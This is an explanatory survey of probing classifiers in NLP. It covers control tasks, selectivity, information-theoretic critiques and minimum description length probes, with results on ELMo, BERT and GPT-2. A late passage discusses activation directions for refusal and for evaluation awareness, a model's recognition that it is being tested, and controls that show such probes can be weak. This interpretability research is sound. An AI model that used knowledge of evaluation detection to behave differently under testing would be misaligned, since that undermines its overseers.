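# Information-theoretic probing and the debate over minimum description length probes

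## What a probe measures and why it is ambiguous

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal states carry about its input. A researcher runs text through a trained network, records the vectors it computes, and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the text from those vectors alone. The property is often grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe predicts the property well on text it was not trained on, researchers commonly conclude that the network encodes it. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups in computational linguistics disagreed about whether that conclusion follows and which measurement should replace plain accuracy.

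Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, in another paper, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on ready-made word vectors. These vectors worked well in applications, but nobody could interpret them directly, and probes offered a way to study what information they contained. Some early researchers took a good probe score as a sign of the representation's quality, and others took it as a sign that the information was readable or extractable. Belinkov notes that researchers often didn't define these terms precisely.

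### The probing procedure

The networks process a sentence in layers. Each layer computes a vector for every word, called the word's representation at that layer, and the next layer takes these vectors as input.

A word type is an item in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Blind" is an adjective in the first sentence and a verb in the second. "Love" is a noun in both, but it is the subject of the first and the object of the second. A contextual representation can distinguish these uses because it also depends on the rest of the sentence, while a vector that depends only on the word type cannot.

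To train a probe, the researcher runs a human-labelled corpus through the network and stores each token's representation with its label. The network's weights stay frozen, because further training could encode the property in the representations being studied. The probe learns to map representations to labels on one part of the corpus, and the researcher measures its accuracy on a held-out part. In Belinkov's notation, the network is a function f, its representation of an input x at layer l is fₗ(x), and the probe is a function g that maps fₗ(x) to a predicted label.

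The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the representation h by a matrix A with one row per label, adds a vector b, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function, giving softmax(Ah + b). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more hidden layers, each with a nonlinear step, between the representation and the scores, so it can combine features of the representation in ways that no weighted sum can. Linear classifiers form one probe family, and MLPs of a given size form another.

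A probe's accuracy depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe itself and the labelled corpus, but researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about the network alone.

### ELMo, BERT and the tagging task

Much of the debate uses the same few tasks and datasets. The main task is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which annotators have given each token one of 45 tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives the usual split: 39,832 sentences (950,028 tokens) for training, 1,700 sentences for development, and 2,416 sentences (56,684 tokens) for testing. A second group of tasks uses dependencies, the grammatical links between pairs of words. In dependency labelling, the probe receives two linked tokens and has to predict their relation, such as "nominal subject".

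The representations come mostly from two models released in 2018. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which consists of two language models that process text in opposite directions. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other from the words after it. Both are LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running state. ELMo produces three representations of every token. The word layer (layer 0) uses only the word's spelling. Layers 1 and 2 are contextual, and each joins a vector from the forward model to one from the backward model.

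*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a Google model with 12 layers in its smaller version and 24 in its larger one. BERT is a Transformer, a network in which the vector at each position can draw directly on every other position. During training, the researchers selected 15 per cent of the tokens, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. Each layer can therefore combine left and right context, whereas ELMo only joins the outputs of two one-directional models.

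Both models are now of historical interest as the subjects of the dispute, but the probing methods are still used. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding software vulnerabilities, describes linear probes after each layer of current language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) implements the description-length probes that Voita and Titov proposed.

### Two explanations for a high score

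Suppose that a representation preserves every word of a sentence. An extreme example would be a vector that stores the sentence letter by letter, with no grammatical analysis. A powerful probe with enough labelled text could still learn to tag the words from those letters, as an ordinary tagging program does with raw text. The probe would score highly because it had learned the grammar from the labelled text.

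Hewitt and Liang (2019) stated in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, given a lossless representation, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task. High accuracy may therefore result from the network's processing or from what the probe itself learned. A low score is also ambiguous, because the property may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the chosen probe family cannot express or cannot learn from the available labels.

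Part-of-speech tagging makes the problem worse because most words are not very ambiguous. A rule that ignores context and gives each word type its most frequent tag gets about 90 per cent of tokens right. Good probes reach about 97 per cent, which leaves only about seven points for distinguishing between representations.

### Probes on untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) brought the problem into the open, although its purpose was to find out which training task teaches a network the most grammar. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on translation, language modelling, predicting neighbouring sentences and reproducing the input, using matched amounts of the same kind of text. They then probed each network for parts of speech with an MLP that had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. As a baseline, they also probed untrained networks,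 whose weights were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1.

When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained networks came within about three points of the best of the trained networks, a bidirectional language model similar in design to ELMo. Zhang and Bowman also retrained the probes on 10 per cent and on 1 per cent of the labelled sentences. The table gives tagging accuracy in per cent for the first LSTM layer, with the language model trained on 63 million sentences.

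| Labelled data for the probe | Most frequent tag per word type | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7–93.8 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5–90.6 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Cutting the probe's data to a hundredth lowers the trained network's score by two points and the untrained network's by nineteen, which puts the untrained network below the rule that ignores context.

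Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. An untrained LSTM still mixes each word with its neighbours, though only randomly, so its state retains a good deal of information about nearby words. Given nearly a million labelled tokens, a probe can recover those words and memorise which tags go with which combinations. To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to name the word a fixed number of positions away from a given token. The classifiers did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks therefore retained less information about nearby words but still supported better tagging, which is fair evidence that their advantage came from something they had learned about grammar.

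Other researchers had found the same effect. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, probed an image classifier for handwritten digits before any training. The random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, trained probes to detect sentences in which a random noun or verb had been replaced with another. The probe's accuracy was 73.3 per cent on an untrained encoder and 73.2 per cent on the same encoder after training on English-French translation. However, the untrained encoder used pretrained word vectors, so it already contained some information about language.

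The small-data test separates trained from untrained networks, but the advantage of training is three, five or twenty points depending on how many labelled sentences the experimenter allows. The method provides no way to choose the right number of sentences. In response, Hewitt and Liang gave the probe a second task that it can only memorise, while Voita and Titov counted the effort of learning as part of the score.

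### Linear and nonlinear probes before 2019

One could also limit the probe itself. Alain and Bengio used only linear probes and compared them to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. One reason for their choice was that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the search for the best weights cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum and the result does not depend on chance in training. The other was that the last layer of a typical classification network is itself a linear classifier, so a linear probe shows how far an earlier layer has already brought the data towards the form the last layer needs. Peters and colleagues probed ELMo with a linear classifier for a similar reason. It adds so little capacity that they considered it a direct test of the representations.

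The argument for larger probes is that a network may not store a property in linear form. Conneau and colleagues built ten tasks on sentence vectors, each with 100,000 training sentences, partly so that they could train larger probes if the properties were not linearly readable. Their appendix repeats the experiments with logistic regression, a linear method, and most scores barely change. For their translation-trained encoder, accuracy on the tense of the main verb was 87.8 per cent with the linear probe and 89.5 with the MLP. The MLP improved accuracy by more than three points on three tasks: predicting the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree (from 45.7 to 51.7), detecting a swapped word (from 69.9 to 73.2), and detecting clauses in reversed order (from 71.8 to 75.4). Conneau and colleagues write that these tasks arguably need the most nuanced linguistic knowledge.

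The MLP's six extra points on tree depth have two possible explanations. The encoder may store depth in a nonlinear form that only the MLP can read, or it may store simpler facts about the sentence from which the MLP computes depth. The accuracies are consistent with both. By 2019, MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones. A common argument was that the choice of probe hardly mattered, because larger probes raised the scores but tended not to change the ranking of representations. Belinkov calls the evidence for this somewhat anecdotal and adds that the ranking can reverse under measures other than accuracy.

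### Entropy, cross-entropy, divergence and mutual information

Several of the later proposals use four quantities from information theory, which a small example is enough to define. Suppose a corpus contains only nouns and verbs, in equal numbers. Let T be the tag of a token and R its representation, and let R take two values, a and b, equally often. Of the tokens with value a, 90 per cent are nouns, and of those with value b, 90 per cent are verbs.

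Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible tags. With two equally likely tags the entropy is 1 bit. Conditional entropy, H(T | R), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. Here it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

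In the example it comes to about 0.53 bits, so knowing the representation removes slightly more than half of the uncertainty about the tag.

A probe does not have access to the true probabilities p and supplies its own estimates q. Suppose that it gives "noun" a probability of 70 per cent for value a, and "verb" 70 per cent for value b. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over the tags that actually occur, which is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.64 bits. Training a probe normally means making this number as small as possible. The excess over the conditional entropy, about 0.17 bits, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's:

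KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log₂ (p(t) / q(t))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so a probe's cross-entropy can never fall below the true conditional entropy. Pimentel and colleagues built their account of probing on this fact. The error does not affect accuracy in this example, because the probe guesses "noun" for a and "verb" for b and is right 90 per cent of the time, as it would be if its probabilities were perfect.

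Mutual information is defined without any limit on the computation needed to extract it, so any reversible scrambling of R leaves it unchanged, however hard the result is to read. Processing cannot increase it either. By the data-processing inequality, if a network computes Z from Y and Y from the input X, then I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y). Deeper layers therefore hold no more information about the input than earlier ones. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a large image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block. To illustrate, they compared a photograph of a lion with a page of hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape. They concluded that networks produce representations that are convenient to compute with, and that information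 content alone does not capture this.

### The ELMo layer question

The question of which contextual layer of ELMo better represents part of speech recurs throughout the dispute, though the difference between the layers is small. In 2018, Peters and colleagues reported that a linear classifier tagged 97.3 per cent of test tokens correctly using layer 1 and 96.8 per cent using layer 2. When they used the same layers to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words, layer 2 did better, scoring 69.0 against 67.4 for layer 1. They concluded that the lower layer captures more syntax and the upper layer more meaning.

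The tagging half of that conclusion depends on a difference of half a percentage point. Hewitt and Liang found nearly the same gap with a linear probe on the development data, 97.2 against 96.6, but with an MLP it shrank to 97.3 against 97.0. An untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word layer reached 97.1 with the same MLP, slightly more than layer 2. In the language model that Zhang and Bowman trained, which layer did better depended on the amount of probe data. Layer 2 led by 0.2 points with all the labels, but layer 1 led by 0.5 points with 1 per cent of them. Differences this small could come from the representations or from what each one lets a probe memorise.

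Hewitt and Liang raised the layer question in 2019, after their control tasks had favoured layer 2. Voita and Titov proposed description length as the measure in March 2020. In April, Pimentel and colleagues rejected the preference for simple probes and recommended the most accurate probe available. Later that year, Tiago Pimentel and two of those colleagues, Adina Williams and Ryan Cotterell, joined Naomi Saphra to argue that researchers should report a probe's accuracy and complexity together.

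## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang addressed the ambiguity of probe accuracy by training every probe twice, once on the linguistic task and once on a control task with random labels. The network cannot have learned random labels, so the probe can beat chance on them only by memorising its own training data. A probe that does well on both tasks could have reached its linguistic score partly by memorising.

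### Building a control task

A control task keeps the text and the possible labels of a linguistic task and changes only which label goes with which word. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 Penn Treebank tags at random for each word type and gave that tag to every token of the type. If "love" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it has that tag in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". If C(v) is the tag assigned to word type v, the correct output for a sentence x₁, …, x_T is C(x₁), …, C(x_T). Hewitt and Liang drew tags according to their frequencies in the real task, so a tag that is common there is about equally common in the control task.

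Their other task was dependency edge prediction, in which the probe receives a token and must find its head, the word it depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They used rules rather than fixed positions because sentences differ in length.

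A probe can learn the task because each type keeps its label. The labels are drawn independently, so knowing the label of "love" doesn't help predict the label of "blind", and the probe must memorise each type's label separately. It must also identify the word from its vector. For types that never occur in the training data, the probe can only guess. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of evaluation tokens whose types occur in the training data, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

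Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Both accuracies come from the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on the same representation.

Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates the problem with an invented language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network represents each word with one of two symbols, which do not distinguish R from S. If the representation also identifies the word, a probe can memorise from the labelled data which words are R and which are S. The probe then scores well, and the researcher concludes that the network distinguishes R from S, when only the probe does.

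### Results on ELMo's first layer

The main experiments used layer 1 of an ELMo model trained on 5.5 billion words. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the development sentences of the Penn Treebank. The default MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Small discrepancies in the last column come from rounding.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
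| Linear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Two hidden layers, dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

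With default settings, the MLP with one hidden layer beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the small gain on real tags may come from the MLP's greater capacity and may not be evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. Accuracy is measured per token, and a few hundred very common words make up much of any text, so a probe that memorises only those words gets a large share of tokens right.

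Hewitt and Liang therefore compared a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, and rejected Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers.

### Which limits on the probe worked

Researchers usually regularised MLP probes with dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. Dropout made the linear probe more selective but slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on tagging, and no dropout rate between 0.2 and 0.8 reliably made them more selective. This is probably because dropout guards against a gap between training and test accuracy. Most test tokens in the control task belong to word types that the probe saw in training, so a probe that memorises types well has little such gap.

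Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP lost 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags and 12.2 on random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units were needlessly large for this task. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe memorises. With ELMo's 1,024-component vectors, the default linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the 10-unit MLP has fewer than 11,000, yet the MLP is 9.4 points more accurate on the random tags.

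Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tagging, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. For dependency edges, it reduced accuracy too much. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped with both tasks, but only at particular strengths that a researcher would have to search for. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging but made the MLPs more selective on dependency edges.

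The counterpart of the linear probe for dependency edges is a bilinear probe, which scores each candidate head by combining its vector with the token's own vector through a matrix. With default settings it found 89.0 per cent of real heads and 82.4 per cent of random ones, for a selectivity of 6.6. Dropout of 0.4 raised its selectivity to 16.7, the highest figure for this task. (The paper's running text gives 16.7 for the default probe, but its results table assigns that figure to dropout, and the later comparison of layers gives the default probe 6.7.)

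The default MLPs were more accurate on real edges, at 92.3 per cent with one hidden layer and 93.9 with two, but their selectivities were only −0.7 and 1.9. Hewitt and Liang took the gap in accuracy as a sign that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and accepted that a researcher might prefer an MLP here. However, weight decay raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity to 6.2 but cut its accuracy to 90.5 per cent. A bilinear probe with milder weight decay did better on both measures, with a selectivity of 7.9 and an accuracy of 91.0 per cent.

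A negative selectivity means that the random task was easier for the probe than the real one. The edge control requires less memorising than the tagging control, because it has three possible rules per word type and the tagging control has 45 tags. A selectivity of 6 on edges is therefore not comparable to a selectivity of 6 on tags.

### The two layers of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang then kept the probes at their default settings and changed the representation, using the untrained LSTM on ELMo's word layer as a baseline. The paper reports accuracy and selectivity, and the columns for random tags are accuracy minus selectivity.

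| Representation | Linear: real tags | Linear: random tags | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real tags | MLP: random tags | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The linear probe's accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. This higher selectivity comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy is 6.0 points lower on layer 2.

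Hewitt and Liang hypothesised that the pattern comes from word identity, which is a strong clue to a word's tag. Layer 1 is closer to the word layer, so a probe may recover the word more easily from layer 1 than from layer 2. It could then use memorised facts about particular words to tag cases in which a probe on layer 2 depends on what ELMo encodes about the word's role in the sentence. If so, the extra 0.6 points would not show that layer 1 represents part of speech better.

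The control scores support half of this account, since these probes recover word identities less easily from layer 2 than from layer 1. They do not show that the probe on layer 1 gains its 0.6 points by using those identities. According to Hewitt's post, the result is consistent with the hypothesis but only reopens the question. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide whether 5.4 points of selectivity outweigh 0.6 points of accuracy.

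The untrained baseline shows the same problem more clearly. With the MLP, it matches layer 2 on accuracy, which would suggest that ELMo's training added nothing to that layer, but its selectivity is only 1.6, against 8.8 for layer 2. Hewitt and Liang inferred that probes on layer 2 have less access to word identities and must rely on properties that emerged in training. "Must" is a little strong for the MLP, which still gets 88.2 per cent of the random tags right on layer 2. A more direct test would give the probe the word's identity from the start and measure what each layer adds, which is the idea behind the later method of conditional probing.

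Hewitt and Liang also wrote that layer 2 was more selective than layer 1 with every probe on both tasks. Their figures contain one exception. With the bilinear probe on dependency edges, layer 1 has a selectivity of 6.7, compared with 6.2 for layer 2, and is also 5.2 points more accurate.

### Objections to the control task

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs baselines but criticised this one. They pointed out that a lookup table with no learned parameters is the best possible solution to a control task. For a word type that occurs in the training data, the table returns the label it had there, and for any other word it returns the most frequent label overall. Its accuracy is

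1 − (share of unknown tokens) × (error rate of guessing the most frequent label)

Manning's *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* lists 3,649 unknown words among the 129,654 tokens of a standard Penn Treebank test set, or 2.8 per cent. (This split differs somewhat from the one Hewitt and Liang used.) If the most frequent label is right for 13 per cent of the unknown tokens, the table's error rate on them is 0.87, and its overall accuracy is 1 − 0.028 × 0.87, or about 97.6 per cent.

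The calculation is right, but it does little to weaken the control task as a test of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang had already described the same ceiling. A similar table for the real tags gets only about 90 per cent right, which would give it a selectivity of roughly −8. A method that only memorises therefore scores very poorly, as it should.

A more serious problem is that a word can have several labels in the real task but only one in the control task. A probe must distinguish the noun "love" from the verb in the real task and ignore the difference in the control task. Control accuracy therefore does not estimate how much the probe memorised on the real task. It also does not measure the memorising of word combinations that Zhang and Bowman suspected, because each control label depends on a single word type.

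Properties that depend heavily on context can have negative selectivity when the network clearly encodes something about them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks probes over the training of two language models. Selectivity rose steadily during training but was negative at every checkpoint for the length of a dependency link and for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. It was negative because a label fixed by word type was easier to decode than the true value.

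Pimentel and colleagues also asked why memorisation should count against a probe. Knowing a language involves memorising a great deal, especially word meanings, and choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that memorise poorly. The answer depends on whether ELMo or the probe did the memorising. A probe's ability to label "the" as a determiner is evidence about ELMo only if ELMo learned this in training, not if the probe learned it from the labelled corpus. Selectivity cannot separate the two cases on the real task. It can only favour probes with little room to store such facts, and that restriction lowers the one-layer MLP's score by 0.1 points on tagging but 1.8 on dependency edges. Pimentel and colleagues would not accept the distinction, since in their account learning a task and finding it in the representation are the same thing.

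Both sides also cited the probes' mistakes as evidence. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the corpus tags "rental" as an adjective. The linear probes were better at identifying singular proper nouns (NNP). In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLPs often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun (NNPS). Hewitt and Liang hypothesized that the MLP detects the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combines them into a label, so the error would come from the probe rather than from ELMo.

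Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that more complex probes are more accurate overall and so misread the representation less often, which means that a researcher worried about such errors should use the best probe available. They also took the tie between layer 2 and the untrained baseline as a sign that the MLP was still too weak. The NNPS errors do not settle the disagreement, because Hewitt and Liang did not test their explanation, and the argument from overall accuracy relies, for tagging, on a difference of 0.1 points.

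### Selectivity in terms of information

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. If T is the tag and R the representation, a probe's cross-entropy is

H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Because the entropy of the tags is fixed, a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information, which depends on the representation, or from a small divergence, which depends on the probe.

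They then rewrote selectivity with cross-entropy in place of accuracy, subtracting the probe's cross-entropy on the real task from its cross-entropy on the control task. The result is

I(T; R) + KL(control task) − KL(real task) + a constant

where each KL term is the probe's divergence on that task. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Labels fixed by word type are not, but the formula keeps its form, with a different constant, for any representation that preserves the word's identity.

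Layers are hard to compare by selectivity because, under the formula, it rises both when a representation carries more information about the tags and when the probe does worse on the control task. Layer 2 of ELMo could lead in selectivity entirely because the probe does worse on the control task.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, a control function, which removes information from the representation and leaves the labels unchanged. The two criteria have nearly the same error term. To see whether they agree in practice, Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They called this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion agreed no better, with correlations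 between 0.06 and 0.18. Belinkov repeats the conclusion that the criteria are almost equivalent. Correlations this close to zero hardly support that conclusion, since researchers using different criteria could easily choose different probes.

### A prompt-based probe with a high control score

An experiment with prompts exposed a weakness in the idea that control accuracy measures the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used no separate classifier. To tag the word "brand" in a sentence, they gave GPT-2 the sentence followed by "brand" and took the tag from the model's prediction of the next token. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the sentence. The table compares this method with two ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

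| Probe | GPT-2: real tags | GPT-2: random tags | Selectivity | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the copy with random weights, the prompt was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which gets 12.58 per cent. The prompt therefore appears to learn very little on its own, and by that test it is the best of the three methods. But on the control task with the trained GPT-2, it got 74.48 per cent of the random tags right, more than either ordinary probe, so it had the lowest selectivity.

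Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that the probe alone solves the control task. If that were true, its score should not depend much on the underlying network, yet all three methods did much worse on random tags when GPT-2's weights were random. They concluded that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's layer comparison already contained evidence of this, because the same linear design scored 75.7, 71.2 and 65.2 on random tags across the three representations. The network's training does not include the random labels, but it can make the words easier for a probe to recognise and the labels easier to attach.

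The test with random weights also has a weakness. Li and colleagues suggest that a learned prefix steers the network's computation, and that random weights may produce too much noise for the prefix to learn anything. If so, the score of 13.14 shows only that a prefix cannot steer an untrained network. When the network is trained, a prefix can memorise thousands of arbitrary labels, as the score of 74.48 shows.

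### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks are now standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing studies. Its summary describes the labels only as random and omits the rule that each word type keeps its label. Without that rule, a probe can learn nothing from the control task that carries over to new text. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) used a fresh random label for every token, so the control stayed at chance and selectivity tracked accuracy almost exactly. Between two locations in one network, selectivity rose by 26.70 points and accuracy by 26.71.

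*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) followed the original procedure closely. It built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset for African languages, and probed seven multilingual models on Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin, using an MLP with 50 hidden units. Selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo, whose language family is poorly represented in the models' training data. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end. Aduah and Meyer interpret this pattern as showing how grammatical knowledge is distributed across the layers. The ELMo results suggest some caution, since selectivity would also rise if word identities became harder to recover in deeper layers.

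Aduah and Meyer did not use control tasks for their other two properties. A news topic belongs to a whole text, so there is no word type to attach a random label to, and a named entity can span several words. Belinkov had noted the same difficulty with properties of sentences. They used untrained networks as the baseline in both cases.

Control tasks also lose their purpose when the test words never occur in the probe's training data, because a probe cannot look up a memorised label for a word it has never seen. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how language models count characters, omits them for this reason. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* used control tasks with probes for the statistics of short word sequences, although the training and test sequences were separate. The control scores fell below zero, so selectivity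 came out higher than the real probe's score.

Other researchers have built controls around properties other than word type that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to success. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control.

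Researchers now use similar controls when studying directions in a model's activations. To find a refusal direction, for example, a researcher subtracts the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The projection of a new activation onto this vector serves as its score. The direction may still separate the examples for reasons unrelated to refusal, even though this method has no classifier whose capacity needs limiting.

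Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapted Hewitt and Liang's idea to this case. The paper is mainly about directions for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it, with refusal as a second example. For directions built from n pairs of contrasting prompts with activations aᵢ and bᵢ, the label-randomised control is

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

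where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This keeps the prompts and the procedure and destroys only the meaning of the labels. A second control uses a random vector that changes from layer to layer about as gradually as the real directions do. Such baselines are necessary because studies usually report the best result over all layers, so even a meaningless direction scores above chance.

When Noël applied the label-randomised control to published evaluation-awareness scores, the meaningless directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published values. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, including refusal, only three real directions outscored their control by two standard deviations. The refusal results are hard to interpret because the real directions separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so the score has no room to rise. A classifier that only counts words separates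 the requests nearly as well, so a high score on this data is weak evidence of an internal representation of refusal.

Two further studies use random directions as controls in tests of behaviour. Both add a refusal direction to a model's activations and observe whether the model refuses more often. The controls are needed because any disturbance of the same size might have the same effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions of equal length and one derived from shuffled labels had no effect at a small dose. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tests a refusal direction in models that answer questions about images, under seven sets of instructions. It runs the random and shuffled controls under only two of them, with a single random seed, and therefore limits its claim that the effect is specific to the refusal direction.

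## Minimum description length probes

Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by giving the probe less data, and Hewitt and Liang separated real from random labels by making the probe smaller. The experimenter had to choose how much data to use or how small to make the probe. Voita and Titov made the effort needed to predict the labels part of the score. They measured the codelength, which is the number of bits a sender would need to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the representations. The codelength is small only if the probe predicts well and is easy to describe or learn. The idea comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 and which holds that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them.

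### Sending labels with the help of a probe

Suppose the sender has n tokens with representations x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ, and the receiver has only the representations. If there are K possible labels and no probe, the sender can encode each label in log₂ K bits. This is called the uniform code, and its total length is n log₂ K bits.

A probe that both people hold allows a shorter message. In an efficient code, an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and one to which it gives 0.95 costs 0.07 bits. (Fractions of a bit are possible because the sender encodes many labels together.) The labels then cost

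−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

which is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the dataset.

The receiver needs the probe to decode the labels, so the sender must either transmit the probe or make sure that the receiver can rebuild it. The full codelength is therefore the number of bits needed to convey the probe plus the number needed to encode the labels given the probe. If the codelength left out the probe, a huge probe that had memorised the whole corpus would make the labels seem to need almost no bits, even though the sender would still have to convey the memorised facts inside the probe.

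The mutual information I(T; R) is the most bits per label that a probe can save, on average, compared with a code based on tag frequencies alone. But high mutual information does not guarantee a short code, because the probe that extracts the information can be hard to describe or to learn.

### The variational code

Voita and Titov used two ways of conveying the probe. In the first, the sender transmits the weights. The two people agree in advance on the probe's architecture and on a prior α, a probability distribution over its possible weights. If the probe has m weights and the sender gives each to a precision of ε, the total length is

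−log₂(α(θ) εᵐ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where θ stands for all the weights together. The product α(θ) εᵐ is approximately the prior probability of the small box of weights around θ, and its negative logarithm is the cost of naming that box.

This code is wasteful for neural networks because it gives every weight the same precision. The probe in the main experiment had about two million weights, so even one bit per weight would come to 2,000 kilobits, more than twenty times the length of the best code Voita and Titov found. Most weights can vary a good deal without affecting the predictions, so the code need not send them exactly.

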